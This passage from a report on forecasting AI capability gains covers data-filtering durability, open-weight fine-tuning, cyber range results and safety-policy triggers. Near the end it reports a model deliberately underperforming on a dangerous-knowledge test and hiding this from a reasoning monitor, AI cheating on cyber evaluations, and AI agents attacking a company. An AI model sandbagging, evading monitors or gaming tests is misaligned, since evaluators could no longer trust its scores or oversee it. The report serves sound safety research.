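That decision relied partly on the finding that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass this test but together push capabilities to a dangerous level. If each release is allowed to score two points higher than the best existing model, ten releases can add twenty points.

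### Open-weight models in 2026

The gpt-oss results are more than a year old, and the cyber results in particular no longer describe the strongest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports Anthropic's comparison of its Mythos model with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. In 410 sandboxed attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete browser exploits and Mythos produced 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Anthropic competes with the developers of all three open-weight models, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

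In biology, RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, describes tests in which several open-weight models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Her team also found it cheap and easy to remove the open-weight models' safeguards. The leading closed models have also become better at handling protocol errors, the weak point of gpt-oss. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists scores from 77.5% to 93.7% on a test with the same name as the one used for gpt-oss, though perhaps in a different version.

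These comparisons tested models as released or with their safeguards removed, but not after training for greater skill, so they don't show how much skill an adversary could add to a 2026 model. The gain could be smaller than for gpt-oss if newer models start closer to their ceilings, or larger if they have more hidden ability to elicit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating adversarial fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

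### Withholding viral data from protein models

Developers of biological models often try to limit misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested how well this works and how hard it is to undo. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and several other institutions.

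A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. The team trained such models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The team compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size to measure how much capability filtering removed and how much fine-tuning restored.

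The researchers tested how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, ranked mutations by their measured effects in the laboratory, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The filters harmed performance on viral proteins more in larger models. For ranking mutations, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation with laboratory results by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. The effect was not statistically significant in the smaller models. Amino acid prediction and mutation ranking hardly changed on non-viral proteins, and contact prediction improved slightly in the largest models.

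Larger filtered models still did better on viral proteins, but scale helped them less. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filter removed about 64% of the benefit of scale, with a 95% interval from 40% to 87%.

Much of the effect came from the virus family that the unfiltered models predicted best. This family accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline in ability to predict hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which that model's decline in ranking mutations was statistically clear. The average across viral proteins is therefore a poor guide to how filtering affects a model's predictions for any particular virus.

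Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. The table gives the compute needed for two of the tests, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals during training.

| Parameters | Hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | below 0.04 | below 0.15 |
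| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case cost less than 80 dollars in computing time. This figure leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

For hidden amino acids, the compute required grew roughly with the 1.7th power of model size between 150 and 650 million parameters. A forecaster who extrapolated from those results alone would have predicted about 58 exaFLOPs at 3 billion parameters, about three times the actual figure, because compute grew only roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

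This uncertainty matters for Maiwald and colleagues' suggestion that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. For a model a hundred times larger, the cost would be $5,000 to $8,000 if it grew in proportion to model size, but as much as $190,000 under the steeper power law.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size. They had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models improved faster per training step, but they also had more to regain, and this outweighed their faster improvement. The team notes that the result contradicts earlier work by Rathi and Radford on GPT-2 language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

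The evidence for this growth comes mostly from the smaller models. Each token takes about four times as much compute at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so for hidden amino acids, the ranges in the table are consistent with the largest model needing anywhere from three-quarters to 1.4 times as many tokens as the next largest. Because there is only one seed per model, the disagreement with the GPT-2 result is unresolved.

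Some groups of viruses also recovered faster than others. At 650 million parameters, some had caught up by the first test, while the slowest needed the 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs shown in the table. As a small side effect, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time the viral gap of about 0.4 nats had closed.

### Fast, slow and partial recovery

Filtering seemed more durable in a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, first published in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge about these threats, and their general abilities did not suffer.

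The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models regained the knowledge slowly and only in part over 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of it.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment does not support so strong a claim. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that a longer run would cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for the run O'Brien and colleagues carried out costs about 50 dollars, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100. But the models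 still resisted after that run, so the cost of a full recovery remains uncertain.

The language models were also fine-tuned on less data relative to pretraining, equal to about 0.06% of their pretraining tokens, while the protein models recovered with up to about 0.4%. Text and proteins are too different for a direct comparison, but recovery in *Deep Ignorance* could look slow partly because of where the run ended. A forecaster would need to know how performance changes with further fine-tuning.

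In genome models, the speed of recovery depended strongly on the test. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, except for viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

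Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, and guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. On the viruses used in training, median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On the held-out viruses, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, compared with 3.73 for the control, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The model had learned its training examples much better than anything general about viruses.

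Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus absent from all of the model's training data. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.5, but much worse than a specialised tool, which reached 0.8. The original model and the control did no better than guessing.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the same version of Evo 2. When they left one virus species out of the fine-tuning data but included its close relatives, the model's perplexity on that species fell to its level on familiar DNA in less than one GPU-hour. When they left out a whole genus, the next larger group, perplexity fell by about 20% in one experiment but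 remained above the familiar level, and it did not fall significantly in another.

The model also got better at ranking mutations. About 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning raised its average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an unfiltered protein model. But Wei and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.159, by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely changed the formula's score. The model apparently already had much of the relevant information, so the gain in its ordinary score was at least partly elicitation.

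On a third test, predicting virulence, the same kind of formula already gave a moderate correlation before fine-tuning, and further training improved the best result by only about 5%. Perplexity dropped sharply during that training, so a forecaster who used it to predict performance on this test would have expected a much larger gain.

The researchers' own expectations were only partly correct. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that knowledge missing from pretraining would be hard to restore, and their models did resist far longer than models with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues were wrong about how many tokens larger models would need. Wallace and colleagues expected improvements in the targeted areas without dramatic changes elsewhere, which fits their biology results better than their cyber results. Wei and colleagues call the rapid transfer between related species unsurprising,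 given how similar such viruses are, but they wrote this after seeing the result. All these expectations concern only direction, so they cannot be scored like the interval forecasts described earlier.

### What a forecast would need to know

Similarity between the fine-tuning data and the test data best predicted recovery in the genome models. A close relative in the fine-tuning data helped a great deal, but a distant one often didn't. The protein models depended on similarity in a comparable way during pretraining. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses from the pretraining data, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed.

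Filters that remove more data also do more damage, but not in proportion. In the protein model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries did only 1.6 times as much damage. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and had no such reduction.

By contrast, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to the score expected from guessing. Removing every document on a subject removes most of its facts, but halving a collection may not, because the remaining documents may contain the same facts.

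Suitable data can cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than 200,000 dollars for the expert-made datasets and tests they drew on, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an adversary tens of thousands of dollars. They also say that the relationship between effort spent on data and its effect in training is not well understood. A forecast that counts only GPU-hours would leave out the cost of data, which may be the larger cost for a language model and close to nothing for a protein model trained on public sequences.

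The effect of model size is harder to assess because, of these studies, only Maiwald and colleagues' varied it systematically. Larger protein models lost more through filtering and took more resources to restore, but large language models may not follow the same curve. The protein study also covers only one architecture, and its models had less pretraining than the published versions. The effect of filtering was still growing when pretraining ended.

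How much a model gains from fine-tuning depends on more than its parameter count. Gpt-oss had little left to gain from more reinforcement learning in cyber, whereas Evo 2 had information about mutations that its ordinary outputs did not show. Neither genome study had a version of Evo 2 trained without the data filter, so neither could measure how much of the filter's effect fine-tuning had undone. The protein study did have unfiltered versions of its models. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model's viral score and the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, which shows that even permitted data can restore part of a missing skill.

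### One campaign instead of a series of rounds

All these experiments include many training steps, and some include tests at several points during training. But the data and selection criterion stayed the same within each run, so the intermediate results belong to one training curve rather than to separate rounds. Wallace and colleagues came closest to a second round when they added targeted material after early experiments had exposed the weakness in protocol errors. That single correction gives no basis for predicting what a fifth would achieve.

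The designs suit the researchers' questions, which don't require finding out where improvement would end. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an upper estimate of what an adversary could do with it now. A team testing a filter wants to know how much training cancels its effect, so it can reasonably stop once the model performs as well as an unfiltered one.

Safety precautions also make it difficult for outsiders to run a longer series of fine-tuning rounds. Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their weights nor their training code, so other researchers can't fine-tune these models further. Real adversaries could continue past the point where these studies stopped, and several groups could modify the same release in different ways. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends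 that developers consider a distribution of possible later variants instead of a single model. A single campaign like those in the two studies samples one variant from the well-funded end of that distribution.

### Test scores and real-world harm

A fine-tuned model that scores higher on one of these tests doesn't necessarily make an attack more likely or more damaging. As Guerra explains in the RAND interview, getting information from a model is only one small step toward an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and deploy the result, and could fail at any point.

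Suppose an attack requires five independent steps, and a model raises the chance of completing one of them from 10% to 60%. If the other four each have a 10% chance, the overall probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. If they each have a 90% chance, it rises from about 7% to 39%. The improvement is sixfold in both cases, but the added risk is more than 6,000 times larger in the second, and a test of the one step contains no information about the other four.

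The cyber tests are closer to the real activity, since an attacker could use a working exploit. But Wallace and colleagues note that their simulated networks are simpler than real companies' networks. They regard a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks, but don't regard a good result as proof that it has reached the High level. A poor result is strong evidence only if elicitation was good, because a capable model that was trained badly will also get a poor result.

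The connection between score and harm is even weaker for biological models. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet translates changes in their measures into biological risk. Wei and colleagues say that the correlations in their mutation tests remained modest after fine-tuning and that their findings do not directly show a real-world threat.

Perplexity could also understate the risk. Black and colleagues point out that someone seeking to cause harm can tolerate far more failures than someone developing a medicine. Because perplexity is an average, a model with a worse score might therefore be more worrying than one with a better score, if it occasionally produces something new that works. Tests of a model on its own can also miss what it can do with other tools. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, answered questions about withheld subjects well when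 the relevant text was in the prompt.

Guerra says that it is very hard to test the risk along the whole path from a model's answers to an attack, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. The risk also depends on who uses the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The number of these actors and their resources affect the risk as much as the model's score does, and fine-tuning experiments can't measure either.

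## Successive releases of deployed models

Companies repeatedly retrain their models and release some of the new versions, and outside testers score many of these releases on tasks relevant to misuse. The scores cover the strongest models available, which few controlled experiments do. However, the releases differ in uncontrolled ways, so it is much harder than in a controlled experiment to tell why a score changed.

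### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

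The success rate doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but these counts alone don't establish that the model improved. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would divide nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the twenty attempts succeed, 62,120 are at least as uneven as the observed result, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

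The checkpoints may still differ in ability, since an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. With ten attempts each, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to bring the p-value below 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint.

Results from a second range (a simulated network built for such tests) strengthen the evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07.

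AISI describes the newer checkpoint as a later iteration of the same model and concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. It doesn't describe the training between the two checkpoints, so comparing them can't show how much training the gain took.

The reported number of successful attempts can also change without any announced change of model. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May report.

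### A doubling time that kept shrinking

AISI also tracks progress across many models by their time horizon, which is the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. The British government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the same figure. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

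Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. As a rough illustration, a time horizon of 16 minutes would take 39 months to reach eight hours at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks rated at eight hours or more, every time. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for the best models, which would exaggerate the contrast, but probably not by enough to explain it.

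The February estimate looked stable because leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows how much the fit depends on individual models, but not whether the next models will follow the same curve. A forecaster who used that range as a prediction interval would have been far too confident.

AISI's longest task takes only 12 hours, so its tests can't measure how far the two newer models exceeded the trend. The estimates also depend on the token limit. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. According to AISI's summary of a later study, raising such limits changes both how capable the best models appear and how fast they appear to improve.

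Two other estimates of the recent rate are within about a month of AISI's February figure. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the time horizons that METR, a research non-profit, measured on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Here too, the longer period gives a slower rate, as it would if progress were accelerating. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much history to use, and that choice can affect a forecast more than the error around any single fit.

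In 2026, AISI also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter lag continued, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

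### A harder range, solved on first use

AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

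The prediction had a deadline, so it could be checked, and it was wrong. The error fits a pattern. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster than AISI's forecasts throughout 2026, even though AISI kept revising them upward. A forecaster who repeatedly has to revise in the same direction is probably putting too much weight on the old trend. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That assessment describes current evidence and doesn't give a rate for the next release.

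Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. The range may therefore have been easier than AISI thought when it made its forecast. This wouldn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, if all three faced the same setup.

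Success rates for finishing the range no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, so a forecaster who tracks only those rates would see no progress between the two releases. But the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the cost saving comes from price cuts, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

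### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

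In December 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach its "High" classification for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The accompanying results, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, showed that scores on capture-the-flag contests had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity.

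GPT-5.6 was still rated High later in the year. OpenAI wrote in its system card (the safety report published with a model) that the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. In August, OpenAI said that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The first Critical rating came about seven months after the first High one.

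Both warnings proved right, but they can't be scored as predictions because words like "may" and "might" would also have been consistent with a model that fell short. Both also came shortly before the classification, when OpenAI already had strong models to test, so they provide little evidence that the company could have predicted the level before training.

The biology assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores with danger thresholds and usually with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. It contains no numerical forecast made before training. Some thresholds draw on surveys of outside experts, who judged how high a score should be before it causes concern rather than predicting how high the next model would score.

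The levels are also too coarse to measure gains. A model can improve considerably and stay within High, as the releases between February and August did, and there is no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same cyber classification as its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, interprets the test results as a moderate improvement, but Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found no improvement.

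Whether a model has reached the Critical threshold depends on what counts as hardened. OpenAI judged that Astra had, based partly on expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, however, concludes that the observed capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Forecasters who agree about Astra's abilities could therefore disagree about whether a forecast of "Critical by September" came true.

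### One pair of releases, different gains

The jump in cyber classification did not come with a comparable jump in biology. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The first score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, the next three from Irregular, and the rest from the system card, which includes tests by SecureBio.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
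|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Predicting how well virus shells package (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations ($R^2$) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting virus entry into cells (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
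| Human pathogen capabilities | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Rebuilding biological AI models from papers | 69% | 83% |

Astra improved at several cyber tasks but not at evasion, and at some biology tasks but not at others, so a single forecast of overall improvement would have predicted these results poorly. Among the biology tasks listed, the largest gain was on one that requires a lot of programming. This suggests that general skill at long technical tasks may have contributed more than new biological knowledge, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

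For some biology tests, OpenAI also scored a "helpful-only" version of Astra. The helpful-only and standard versions differ in how OpenAI trained them to handle requests, so they come closer to sharing a base model than most numbered releases do. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on protein mutations and 0.45 on virus entry, while the standard version scored 0.40 and 0.42. These differences were as large as several of the differences between Astra and its predecessor.

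### What else changes between releases

Version numbers don't show whether two releases share a base model. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol can't be attributed to extra fine-tuning alone. The 49-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is similarly hard to attribute, because the later model was also specialised for programming.

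The tests also change. In its Astra report, OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag test and another cyber benchmark because scores were too close to the maximum to show further gains. It also changed the scoring of ExploitBench slightly, which raised scores overall, and improved the grader of another benchmark. A forecast that extrapolated the rise from 27% to 76% would have reached the maximum within two months and could not have predicted any gains after that.

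Old questions can also enter the training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated for this reason, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that set, so contamination can't explain the whole gain.

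Refusals create a different problem because a model's score depends on how they are counted. On a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as failures and 90.0% when they counted as successes. If these figures come from one pass through the test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does on its own tests, would give 86%. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its adjusted biology scores mostly to safety training that made Astra refuse more often. A forecast of the adjusted score could therefore fail even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

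Models might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they were also told to hide this, Astra evaded a monitor of its written reasoning about nine times out of ten, while the monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. Astra can therefore hide its ability, but this doesn't show that it did so in the published tests. Still, thezvi suspects that something similar lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses.

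A score can rise because a model has become better at cheating on the test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to the summary of its July 2026 study.

Scores also depend on the time and computation allowed during a test. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. If a tester raises the limit between two releases, the newer model benefits from the higher limit as well as from its training. With a fixed limit, scores remain comparable but may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

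The public sees only the models that companies choose to release or share with testers. Suppose a developer trains five candidates whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek reasoning experiment, and releases the best. On average, that model scores about 5 points above the typical candidate. If the previous release was the only candidate of its generation, selection alone would create an apparent gain of about 5 points. Delays make gains look smaller because they hide models that already exist. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

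### Rules that assume a rate of gain

Safety rules need a way to decide when a model has changed enough to test again. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, used two triggers: a fourfold rise in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both work only if a model is unlikely to gain a dangerous ability before it reaches the trigger.

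Reinforcement learning can produce a large gain with much less than a fourfold increase in total compute. On a sigmoid with an exponent of 1.7, as in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, quadrupling the reinforcement learning compute around the midpoint takes a model from 24% to 76% of its eventual gain. If reinforcement learning initially used 5% of all training compute, this would raise the total by only 15%. Adjusting for better algorithms might increase that figure, but doing so would require the developer to know how effective the new training was before testing it.

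The six-month limit covers slow accumulation of this kind, but in 2026 models could improve a lot in six months. No publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones" before April, and GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve the much harder "Zero Energy", came out about five months later. These models came from different companies, so they don't show how much one lineage can gain in that time. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints, which AISI reported on in successive months, come closer to showing this.

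Time horizons grow 1.7-fold in six months if they double steadily every 8 months, and 2.4-fold if they double every 4.7 months. A developer can allow for such growth by testing with a safety margin, such as acting when a model reaches half the dangerous level. This protects against a faster trend, but an abrupt gain could exceed any margin based on past growth.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around periodic Risk Reports. These don't depend on measuring effective compute, and they can cover safeguards as well as test scores. But each report describes the models that existed at the time of writing. If a capability appears soon afterwards, the next scheduled report may come too late unless something else triggers a new assessment.

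Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares small developers who make routine adjustments, but it is far too high as a measure of danger. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models regained nearly all their withheld ability after fine-tuning on at most about 0.4% as many tokens as in pretraining. At equal compute per token, that is about 80 times below the Commission's threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute.

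Lowering the threshold to catch such cases would also cover a vast number of harmless modifications. It would do little about malicious users, who are unlikely to report their modifications. For open-weight models, the original developer's worst-case fine-tuning tests are a better safeguard because they happen before release.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Writing one in advance avoids the main weakness of retesting, which can find a dangerous ability only after training has produced it. But the argument must then rely either on a forecast of the model's abilities or on safeguards that would work even if the forecast were wrong. Given AISI's missed forecasts, relying on safeguards is safer.

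A size limit would also miss small runs that elicit abilities the model already has. OpenAI faced this problem when it tightened its controls after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, so size was evidently not its only criterion.

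Developers could rely less on an assumed rate of gain if they tested every checkpoint before anyone used it. Once a test exists, running it can be fairly inexpensive. Twelve runs of "Zero Energy" would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. But a checkpoint that failed all twelve could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, which might be enough for an attacker who can retry privately.

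## Forecasts checked against later results

AISI's prediction about "Zero Energy" was wrong, but it was a real forecast because AISI committed to it before knowing the result. Most of the curves described earlier were fitted to results researchers already had. In a smaller group of studies, a person or program had to predict an outcome without seeing it.

### The rest of a training run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models to predict how training runs would continue. They collected 682 real runs from public logs, covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each run, the forecaster saw the first 20% of the curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of its code. It then predicted the curve at eight later points, giving a median and an 80% interval for each.

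The baseline was the last observed value, repeated to the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues scored each forecaster by its skill $S$, which compares its error with the baseline's:

$$S=1-\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{e_i}{e_i^{0}}\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the forecaster's average error on run $i$, $e_i^{0}$ is the baseline's error on the same run, and $n$ is the number of runs from one source. The full score averages over sources in the same way. If a forecaster's error is 20% of the baseline's on one run and 80% on another, the geometric mean is 40% and the skill is 0.6. Repeating the last value scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0.

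On the 150 fine-tuning runs, the best language models had a skill of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the best curve-fitting program, which was given only the numbers. For the 100 runs from Marin, an open model-building project, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error in training loss was 0.028, compared with 0.097 for the baseline. For the 50 runs from Open-R1, a project to reproduce a reasoning model, the errors were 0.069 and 0.108. The overall scores may not hold for other kinds of fine-tuning, because the runs came from only these two sources and all the Marin runs came from a single sweep, a set of runs that differ only in a few settings.

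All the runs had finished before the test, so a language model could have seen some of the logs during training. Zhao and colleagues therefore also collected 129 newer runs, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had a skill of 0.74. Memorised logs are thus unlikely to explain most of the skill, although the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol hasn't documented the model's training cutoff.

More information didn't always improve the forecasts. Adding the description, settings and code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.06 but lowered Claude Opus 5's by 0.19, to the same level as the curve-fitting program's. Nearly all of that drop came from the Open-R1 runs, where Claude Opus 5's average error rose from 0.057 to 0.119, which was worse than repeating the last value.

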